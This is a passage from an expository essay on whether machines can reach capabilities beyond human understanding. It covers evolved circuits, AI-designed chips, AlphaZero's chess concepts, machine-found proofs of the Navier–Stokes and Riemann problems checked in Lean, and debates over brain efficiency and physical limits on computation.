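For most technology, the case for a difference of degree is probably stronger, because engineers can often find new concepts that make an unmanageable problem manageable. If that case is right, a larger mind *m* has the same *R*(*m*) as a human-scale mind and only obtains more of it by a given date. The practical difference could still be enormous. If people needed a billion years to find a design that a larger mind could find in an afternoon, they would never have it.

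People might still benefit from the larger mind's work. Wolfram expects it could give them a rough version of its thoughts, as an adult might explain something to a five-year-old, but they would miss many of its abstractions. He compares them to a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and recognizes only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". Unlike the dog, people could ask for a design, build it and test whether it worked as promised.

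## Technology and mathematics that work before people understand them

The inventors of the transistor had a working device before they could fully explain it, and people who built a design from a larger mind would be in a similar position. Limits on what people can explain therefore do not necessarily limit what they can build. Trying variations and keeping the ones that work can produce a design nobody has explained, as long as someone can tell the result of each trial.

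### A wheel that improved through copying

People made good bows for thousands of years without a theory of elasticity. Some anthropologists credit people's ability to reason about causes. Others think each generation kept a few improvements, often found by accident, and copied them without knowing why they helped. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites an experiment by Derex and colleagues (2019) as evidence that technology can keep improving without causal understanding.

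The experimenters gave university students in Lille a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight on each spoke. The wheel rolled down a one-metre sloping track, and the students tried to make it faster by moving the weights. Each student had five tries and then passed on the last two settings, with their results, to the next student in a chain of five. Fourteen chains took part. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle and on where the wheel's centre of mass was at the start.

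The average speed on a student's last try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed about 70% of the gap. After their tries, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Their average score was 4.6 in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth.

In another fourteen chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both causes. Those who inherited a theory about one cause scored better on questions about that cause and worse on questions about the other, and they tried a narrower range of wheels.

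*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that Western students who have learned basic physics and work at a screen may reveal little about people who had to find the materials for a bow and then hunt with it. According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, another study with the same set-up found that understanding did help improve performance. The task also suited trial and error. Each weight had twelve positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels, and a run took about half a minute, so one person could have tested every wheel in about a week of continuous runs. The experiment shows that improvement without understanding is possible, but it is weak evidence that most technology arose this way.

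Copying also has a drawback. *Shared intentionality* points out that someone who learns a technique without learning why it works may be stuck when the usual materials run out or the surroundings change, because adapting it often requires that knowledge.

### A circuit that nobody designed

Blind variation can also produce electronics. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000. He used a chip that a computer can rewire by sending it a string of bits, and he limited the circuit to a corner of ten by ten cells, which took 1,800 bits to specify. He gave the circuit no clock, which an engineer would find awkward because the chip's components respond in billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second.

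The computer began with fifty random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five seconds of tones and scored the output. It then made fifty new strings by copying and mixing the better ones and occasionally flipping a bit. After about 5,000 generations, the circuit gave a steady high voltage for one tone and a steady low voltage for the other. The search took 250,000 trials, or about two weeks at five seconds each. There were some 10⁵⁴² possible strings.

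Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. Most of the hundred cells made no difference, but a few mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They presumably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects, which engineers normally try to keep out of digital circuits. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much, but not all, of the circuit's behaviour.

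The circuit worked less well on a different part of the same chip, and it tolerated only a limited range of temperatures. Every trial had used the same part of one chip in one laboratory, so the scoring had not weeded out circuits that would fail elsewhere. Thompson and Layzell later scored each candidate on several chips at different temperatures and obtained sturdier circuits. Engineers can often predict how cold will affect a design they understand, but if they have bred the design instead, they have to think of the cold beforehand and include it in the test.

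### Chips without familiar parts

Engineers have since applied machine search to more useful devices. In 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues published a method for designing radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals. At the high frequencies these chips use, the shape of the metal on the chip matters as much as the transistors. Engineers usually start from a few familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust the dimensions.

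Karahan and colleagues allowed almost any pattern of metal and empty space. Predicting how a pattern will behave normally requires a physics simulation, which is too slow to run for every candidate. They therefore trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict the result almost at once, and a search program used these predictions to find patterns with the required properties in minutes. The patterns look random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them, but some perform better than conventional designs. He has also said that engineers still need to catch the designs that would not work.

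Engineers understand the physics of these chips. Maxwell's equations, known since the 1860s, describe what happens in every part of the metal. But engineers can't explain what each part is for. A conventional layout is nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, so a person can think about a coil and mostly ignore the rest. In a machine-designed pattern, every patch of metal may affect every other, and there may be no separate modules.

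Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares, each either metal or empty, has 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ possible patterns. Only a tiny share of them would look to an engineer like an arrangement of separate components. Engineers seem to use modular designs partly because human working memory is limited, and some designs improve without modularity. But an engineer who needs a slightly different frequency from a non-modular design may not be able to get it by adjusting one part, and may have to run the whole search again.

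People can build devices of this kind without being able to explain how they work. They could not have reasoned their way to Thompson's circuit, but they set up the search that found it and could tell when it had succeeded. The circuit therefore belongs in *R*(*h*), the set of capabilities that human-scale minds could obtain. Cognitive closure would keep a technology out of *R*(*h*) only if people could neither invent it by reasoning nor recognise progress towards it in a test.

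### Four grandmasters learn from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn afterwards what a machine has found. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract some of its knowledge and teach it to four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

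A neural network represents a chess position as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and searched for directions that accounted for AlphaZero's plans. They kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples and that carried information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They then picked chess positions to illustrate each concept.

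The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles without help. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
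| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, luck would produce a gain this large only a few times in a hundred. But they may not have been, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The fourth player's gain of six percentage points was a single puzzle.

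One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one example, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to a square it could have reached directly. By provoking the pawn move, this seemingly wasteful detour weakened the squares around Black's king, so in one line of play White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. The grandmaster who studied this concept found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles beforehand and in two of four afterwards.

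Another lesson, on playing for space when behind in material, failed. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players often mentioned the right move in their comments and then chose a more familiar one.

The study is therefore fairly good evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman program has learned. It cannot show how much people could never learn, because the concepts had already been screened for how easily another program could learn them.

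### Proofs that nobody has read

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to describe flowing liquids and gases. The question was whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute had named it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

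OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and speeds up without limit, although the fluid starts at rest, the force on it is smooth and its energy stays finite. This case is one of the official versions of the problem. About 10,000 agents worked on it at once, and they had a proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read that much text.

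In October OpenAI published another 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that software can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code called the kernel starts from a few logical axioms and rejects any step that does not follow. The nature of the check is the same whether a person or an unreliable AI wrote the proof. Anyone who trusts the kernel and has read the theorem's statement can accept the theorem without following the proof.

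A kernel can have bugs, and Lean has had some. Programmers have written separate versions in different languages because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, because the kernel only has to go through the proof once, however many failed attempts came before it.

The largest test so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some easily described exceptions. If he was right, prime numbers deviate from their expected distribution as little as possible. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean code.

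A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
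- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, which assume set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run as a program, in case the original contained malicious code. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. The Clay Institute still will not consider awarding the prize until at least two years after an eligible publication, and until mathematicians generally accept the proof.

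At fifty lines to a page, the code would fill 340,000 pages. One person would need 170 years of full-time work to read it at a page an hour, the rate used in the estimate for the classification of finite simple groups. People wrote every part of the classification and at least understood their own parts, but Alpöge released a complete argument before he had mastered it. He admitted in a footnote that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

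### What a checker leaves unchecked

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches what mathematicians intended. Mistakes are easy to make. In Mathlib, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a statement that should exclude zero but doesn't may be true only because of this convention, or false even though the intended theorem is true. The risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because its statement is short and experts examined it before anyone had a proof. It is greater for a new result whose statement and proof both come from the same AI system.

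A Lean proof also does not guarantee that an accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a false proof of this true statement, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong because it gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model wrote a valid proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

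Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another, but the closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both an estimate and the argument for it. They claim only that the Lean code does not show the paper to be right, not that the paper is wrong.

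Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but anyone who reads the paper to learn why may be studying an argument that nobody has checked.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into a formal language is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. Like Turing's result, this rules out any single method that works for every text, but it does not prevent a careful reader from checking that a particular paper and a particular piece of code agree.

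Some of the year's claims have not reached even this stage. On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge posted a paper with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked it. In October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium problem, but the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

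Mathematicians disagree about how much a proof is worth before anyone understands it. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% sure that the Riemann proof was correct, but said that mathematicians had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, and many published results already assumed it. Mathematicians hoped a proof would give them new ideas. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof one did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, and wrote that a proof and an understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

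Unread proofs may soon become very common. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the Navier–Stokes computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the same run would cost a few dollars in ten years. The number of mathematicians able to explain the results will not grow nearly as fast as the cost falls.

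Formal proofs are useful in technology, but they can answer only some of its questions. A proof can establish that a program always stops or that a design meets its specification, but not that a drug is safe, because safety depends on facts about bodies that nobody has written down as axioms. An engineer who uses a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations to build a pump still has to find out whether the equations describe the pumped liquid well enough.

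### The abstraction barrier

These cases bear on the suspicion that AI trained on human writing cannot form really new concepts. Genewein and colleagues, including Alexander Lerchner, call this possible limit the "abstraction barrier". If such systems can only recombine concepts from that writing, they would extend what people can do by working through more combinations, but they would not be a new kind of mind.

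Thompson's circuit is not evidence against the barrier, because the computer found it by testing strings of bits on real silicon, not by learning from human descriptions. In doing so, it accidentally found effects that engineers deliberately avoid. Karahan and colleagues' network learned from simulated physics, and AlphaZero learned from its own games. These cases suggest that a machine can find things outside human practice when it can test them directly, but they do not show what a machine can do with books alone.

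It is hard to tell whether AlphaZero's discoveries in chess are wholly new ideas or new combinations of old ones. Schut and colleagues found that its concepts were related to familiar ones such as space, recapture and king safety, and that the program often weighted these differently from people. This might mean that its ideas are new combinations, but the researchers described them by comparing them with concepts people had already labelled, and that method would make almost any idea look like a combination of those concepts.

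The Navier–Stokes proof fits the barrier better. Quanta Magazine reports that it relied heavily on a method developed by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built solutions from an infinite series of layers, each well behaved by itself, that together produced the infinite speed. But the official problem required a smooth force, and theirs was not smooth. The AI agents seem to have supplied that step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

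Even if the agents only extended a human idea, they finished something that specialists had not, and they did it in four days. Existing ideas can be combined in so many ways that a machine that only recombined human concepts could still make discoveries for a very long time.

In mathematics the barrier is also hard to define. Mathematicians define every new concept in terms of earlier ones, and ultimately a few axioms, so in a formal sense all of mathematics is recombination. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, but it could do so and still contain a very original idea. The barrier must therefore mean that machines fail to find the combinations worth naming, such as the idea of a group. Nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof contains such a combination. Alpöge chose the general approach and Claude supplied key steps, but mathematicians are still working out what those steps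 were.

Mathematics may also be where the barrier matters least. A proof checker gives a machine feedback that does not depend on human opinion, much as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. A machine that studies cells or materials has to wait for experiments, and success in mathematics is only weak evidence that a machine could form new concepts in those fields.

### Explanations that may be too long to follow

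The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the gap between results and understanding will become permanent in some cases. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that advanced AIs will make decisions they cannot explain both accurately and comprehensibly. He also argues that some fully accurate explanations will be impossible for any human to understand.

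His example is a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts with their weights would merely reproduce the network, and the applicant would learn little. An explanation that gives only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted and might have changed the decision.

To show that this is a general problem, Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision with compressing a file without losing data. There are 2ᴺ strings of *N* bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. If a decision corresponds to a string that can't be shortened, no accurate explanation of it is shorter than the full description.

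The counting is correct, but nearly all of those strings are random noise, unlike a trained network, which works because its data contain regularities that make compression possible. The argument also works only if explanations must be completely accurate. The law relating a tyre's pressure to its temperature leaves out the individual molecules, yet most people would say it explains why a tyre gets harder on a hot day. The grandmaster who learned about the provoked pawn move learned enough to solve new puzzles without learning everything that went into AlphaZero's choice.

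Yampolskiy also suggests that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone's understanding, since nobody has scored so high. But IQ measures where a person stands among other people, not how hard a concept is, so a score of 250 does not identify any concept that people cannot learn. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above average, and nobody who has ever lived would be expected to reach it.

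A better argument for his view comes from logic. Suppose there were a computable limit on how long the shortest proof of a theorem could be, given the length of its statement. A computer could then settle any statement by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle every statement. So for any such limit, however large, some theorem's shortest proof exceeds it, and a person could read such a theorem in a minute but be unable to read any proof of it.

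New axioms can sometimes shorten such proofs dramatically, as Gödel noticed in the same year, and the theorems people care about may rarely be of this kind. But the four-colour theorem is a discouraging example. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. In the 1990s other mathematicians reduced the number to 633, which is still too many to check comfortably by hand. Fifty years after the original proof, nobody has found a proof that doesn't need a computer.

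None of this contradicts Deutsch, whose claim allows people unlimited time and memory. Within a human lifetime, however, what people can understand depends on how often someone can compress a long explanation into a few new concepts and teach them. Machines could help, since the systems that produce a proof can also search for a shorter one. They could also produce convincing but false explanations, as Yampolskiy warns. In mathematics, a checker would expose a false step, but only if someone had put the explanation itself into formal language.

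Alpöge expects someone to find a simpler route that makes most of his argument unnecessary, and mathematicians are already trying to turn the code into something specialists can follow. A 500-page book would be nearly 700 times shorter than the code. If mathematicians still need a computer for the argument in fifty years, as they do for the four-colour theorem, it will be a much better example for Yampolskiy than the mortgage.

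## Where physical-limit arguments help a forecast and where they stop helping

Physical limits have numerical values, so a forecaster can check some predictions against them with a few lines of arithmetic. Nobody can calculate a comparable limit on the mind, such as how much of a 17-million-line proof people will eventually understand.

### What the ceilings rule out

Physical limits rule out any forecast in which a physical quantity grows by a constant percentage forever. People now use about 20 trillion watts of power. If that grew by 2% a year, it would equal the Sun's whole output in about 1,500 years. Other stars would not help for long, because even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time. After a thousand years, that volume would take another 260 years to double, while energy use growing at 2% a year doubles every 35.

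Progress also cannot become infinite by a fixed date if every round of improvement takes some minimum time, as making new chips did in the speed explosion. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) extends this point to self-improving AI in general. A round can take anywhere from seconds, for adjusting the software around a model, to decades, for developing a new generation of chip-making machines. No round can be shorter than the time a signal takes to cross the computer, but growth could still be extremely fast.

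Physical limits also prevent computers from replacing understanding with exhaustive search. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. A search over 400 yes-or-no choices has 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. Even if checking each combination took only one operation, 10¹²⁰ operations would not quite be enough to check them all.

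| Computer | Operations | Longest complete search |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's computers, for a year | 3 × 10²⁸ | 94 bits |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop, for a year | 1.7 × 10⁵⁸ | 193 bits |
| The universe, since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 398 bits |

Four hundred bits hold 50 characters of ordinary text, which is shorter than most sentences. Errors in Lloyd's estimate would hardly matter, since a million times as much computation would add only 20 bits. Krauss and Starkman's limit on a civilisation's total future computation is about the same size, so including it would add about one bit. A quantum computer needs only about the square root of the number of steps, so it could search about 800 bits.

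A search that uses clues doesn't have to try every possibility. Thompson's circuits were 1,800 bits long, but his computer still found one that worked because it used the scores of earlier candidates to produce the next ones. Evolution must have been guided in a similar way, since a protein only 92 units long has about 10¹²⁰ possible versions and most human proteins are longer. The calculation therefore refutes a forecast that giant computers will find new technologies by brute force, but not a forecast that they will do so by using clues to guide the search.

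### High ceilings can be close in time

Exponential growth can soon reach even a very high ceiling. If better software increased effective compute tenfold every year, it would use up the twelve orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues allow for software in only twelve years. At the same rate, their 32 orders of magnitude for software, chips and all the Sun's energy together would last 32 years.

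When growth is this fast, a forecaster does not need a precise estimate of the ceiling. A ceiling a thousand times higher would allow only three more years of growth. The growth rate matters much more, because at threefold a year the same twelve orders of magnitude would take 25 years. These dates are the latest possible, and growth could stop earlier for many other reasons.

Growth may show little sign that a ceiling is near. Forethought expects growth to slow as it approaches a ceiling, and uses the logistic curve as a simple model. On that curve, a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling is still growing at nine-tenths of its original rate. A quantity that had grown tenfold every year would keep growing at almost its usual rate until about a year before it began to level off.

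### Whether the brain is already near the limit

In *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argues that evolution has already brought the brain close to the physical limits on efficiency. He wanted to know how far machines could improve after they matched people. If the brain used a million times more energy than necessary, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it. But machines would have little room left to improve by then if the brain was already near the limit.

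Cannell estimates that the brain runs on 10 watts, and calculates how little power a computer of the same general type would need. He treats a wire as a row of pieces about a nanometre long. Passing a bit reliably from one piece to the next takes about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), roughly 55 times Landauer's minimum. If each fibre carries about ten bits per second, the brain's wiring would need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

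He then adds the energy used by synapses, which he compares to multipliers. A multiplication precise to 8 bits needs about 100,000 charged particles if the machine represents numbers by the strength of a noisy signal. The brain's roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses each act about once every two seconds, which is equivalent to 10¹⁴ multiplications per second and would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The two minimums total 0.2 to 2 watts, so the brain uses five to fifty times the minimum. Cannell concludes that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit.

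He thinks the brain is slow for the same reason. Electronic circuits switch about a million times faster, but a brain-like machine running a million times faster would use 10 megawatts. If it were also the size of a brain, it would get hotter than the surface of the Sun unless something cooled it.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, objects that physics does not require most of this energy. A machine needs extra energy to hold a bit steady, but it can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. It can also multiply digitally. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and then discarding them erases at most 16 bits, which takes less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 electronvolts that the reply attributes to Cannell for the same operation. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through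 space carries its data any distance without using any.

*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* offered payment for examining an analysis that its organiser admired but could not judge. One participant looked up the specifications of a real coaxial cable. If one watt of signal enters the cable, 94 milliwatts come out after 100 metres and the rest turns into heat. The cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second, so it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), well over a hundred times less than the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as a minimum. The cable is more than two centimetres thick, so nobody could wire a brain with it, but if Cannell's minimum were a law of nature, it would apply to thick cables too.

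Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, questioned the idea that a wire passes a bit from piece to piece. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole length, so the wire doesn't copy anything from one nanometre to the next. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser had once given a talk on Cannell's views, but the debate left him much more skeptical of them. He still thought many of Cannell's points about brain and computer design were sensible.

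Cannell replied that he had always meant ordinary computers, which erase bits as they compute, and agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He doubts that reversible computers will be practical soon, because hardly anyone works on them. He may well be right, but this is a forecast about what engineers will do, and a thermodynamic limit would hold however many of them worked on reversible computers.

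### Algorithms and energy budgets

Even if Cannell's physics were right, it would not limit how well a machine could think. He explicitly leaves out software, including the methods people use to discover new theories. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* argued similarly that progress depends first on someone finding algorithms as capable as the brain's, however efficient the hardware is.

Counting operations can also be misleading. A person might take two minutes to multiply two long numbers, and the brain performs about 10¹⁶ synaptic operations in that time. A pocket calculator does the same job with a tiny fraction of the energy. Each synaptic operation may use little energy, but the brain performs far more of them than multiplication requires. Cannell accepts that the brain is inefficient at arithmetic but argues that it is efficient at things evolution selected for, such as vision. Nobody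 knows whether proving theorems or designing transistors is closer to vision or to long multiplication.

Machines also do not have to run on the 10 watts that Cannell assigns to the brain. A computer that used a thousand times as much power would draw 10 kilowatts, about as much as one rack in a data centre. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost a dollar an hour. Cannell calculates that once machines matched the brain's efficiency, the world could power as many as a trillion of them. A limit on computation per watt therefore does little to constrain a civilisation that can use more power.

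His argument was mainly against a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own software and becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient on its existing hardware. Energy limits are relevant there because the AI has no time to build anything. But the scenario depends on how much better software could become, which the energy calculation does not establish.

### How much room there is for better software

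Davidson and colleagues conclude that there is a great deal of room for improvement. Their estimate conflicts less with Cannell's than it appears to, because he measures energy per operation and they measure how much a learner gains from each operation. A brain could use almost no energy per operation and still waste most of its operations, like someone who uses an efficient calculator to find square roots by guessing.

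The software figure depends on a comparison with the brain and contains no physical constant. The brain is an example of what is possible, not an upper limit. The assumed rate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, which puts the gap between AI and the brain at five orders of magnitude. The gap would shrink to three orders of magnitude if the brain did 10¹⁷ operations per second, and grow to seven if it did 10¹³.

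Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 work on self-improving software Forethought cites, argue that a ceiling exists because a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs, and no program can be better than the best of them. They acknowledge that this doesn't show where the ceiling is. Nobody could test every program of even 400 bits, and the memory of a single advanced AI chip holds hundreds of billions of bits.

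Eth and Davidson expect the ceiling to be far above human ability. People were the first species able to do science, and there is no reason the first should be the best possible. Abilities also vary widely from person to person, and societies keep gaining from larger populations and more specialisation. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement above human ability, because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped exactly at the limit, but they do not show whether that room is a factor of ten or a factor of a trillion. Eth and Davidson's other reason is that the first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a person uses while growing up, which is also a comparison with the brain.

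Cannell thinks the brain learns about as efficiently as anything its size could. He claims that AlphaZero matched human champions after about 40,000 games, as many as a professional plays in ten years. But he calculates this from 100,000 rounds of training on 4,000 positions each, and that is 400 million positions, not 4 million as he says. At about 100 positions per game, AlphaZero needed 4 million games, a hundred times as many as the professional. The corrected example suggests that machines had a lot to gain before they learned as efficiently as people, but it isn't evidence about how much better than people a learner could be.

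### Limits that could be anywhere

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) accepts that machines will probably surpass human intelligence but doubts that they will then improve explosively. He suggests that intelligence might have limits that arise from its complexity rather than directly from physics. He compares these to Dunbar's number, an observed relation between primates' brain size and group size, which suggests that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that people are close to a limit on intelligence, but little reason to think that the limit must be far above them.

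Neither Cannell's evidence nor Forethought's refutes this position. Human intelligence is the level evolution happened to reach in one species, under constraints that included the size of the birth canal and the supply of food. It would be surprising if that level had any fixed relation to the highest possible one.

Walsh also points out that improvement can level off without reaching an external limit. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 50% more intelligent, the second adds 25% of its original intelligence, the third 12.5%, and so on. The machine could redesign itself forever and never become more than twice as intelligent as it was at the start. Forecasters cannot tell from physics whether the gains would shrink like this.

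Some technologies are already known to be close to their physical limits. A large power transformer passes on more than 99% of the energy it receives, so no future transformer can be 2% more efficient. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, argues that computing hardware may be fairly close as well. He thinks information processing could reach its final state within 250 years if present growth continues and physicists are roughly right about the limits. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A good AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. The difference is about 119 doublings, which would take just under 240 years at two years each.

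This is close only by historical standards, and only if the growth continues. No one knows how to build anything like Lloyd's laptop, and two centuries is a long time for doublings to continue without interruption. Vinding presents his ideas as conjectures.

He also considers what could still change after hardware stopped improving. Civilisations might differ in how much space they occupy, what they know, what goals they have and which algorithms they run, although the best algorithms might converge. A correct forecast of the hardware would therefore leave out much of what people would want to know about such a civilisation, including what it understood.

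### Why a distant ceiling says little

A forecaster can't learn from a physical limit how to approach it or how long that will take. If someone had told a Roman engineer that a machine at room temperature could erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, the figure would have been correct, but he could not have inferred from it that germanium existed or that anyone would make a transistor in 1947.

Physical limits on computing also have no known connection to understanding. Researchers have found that how well a language model predicts text depends in a regular way on the computation used to train it, but these are observations about particular kinds of software. We have no law for predicting how many operations it takes to come up with general relativity, or whether a thousand times as many would produce a better theory. Forethought warns that even unlimited effective compute might not make today's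 kinds of AI good at everything. Much of their recent progress came from tasks where a computer can check the answer, and they might stop improving at tasks where it can't.

Progress may also stop at a lower ceiling. Forethought lists several, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the information in the available training data and flaws in the system that began the process. The laws of physics usually set the highest ceiling, so they are the least likely to be what stops growth. A forecaster who knows only the physical ceiling can say that progress will stop below it, but not where.

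Finally, the calculated ceiling may be wrong. Physicists are confident about some parts of the calculations, such as the speed of light, but they have no complete quantum theory of gravity. Lloyd calculates that the universe could store about 10⁹⁰ bits in matter and energy alone, and 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too, which current theory does not settle. Including gravitational energy would only double his limit on operations.

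The philosopher Carl Hempel described a dilemma about defining "physical" that also applies to forecasts based on physical limits. The laws of physics can mean the ones in today's textbooks, which are probably incomplete, or the true and final laws, which nobody can calculate with yet. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* proposes treating limits on information processing, such as Lloyd's, as constraints on physics as a whole. This would be useful if those limits survived changes in the rest of physics, but no one can be sure they will.

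Vinding replies that new physics would only move the limits, because people would presumably exhaust any newly discovered possibilities too. This is a good reason to believe that some limit exists, but a forecaster needs to know where it is. The physicist of 1890 in Clarke's story was right that the energy in a piece of uranium was finite, but this didn't help him estimate how much there was.

### Looking for a route

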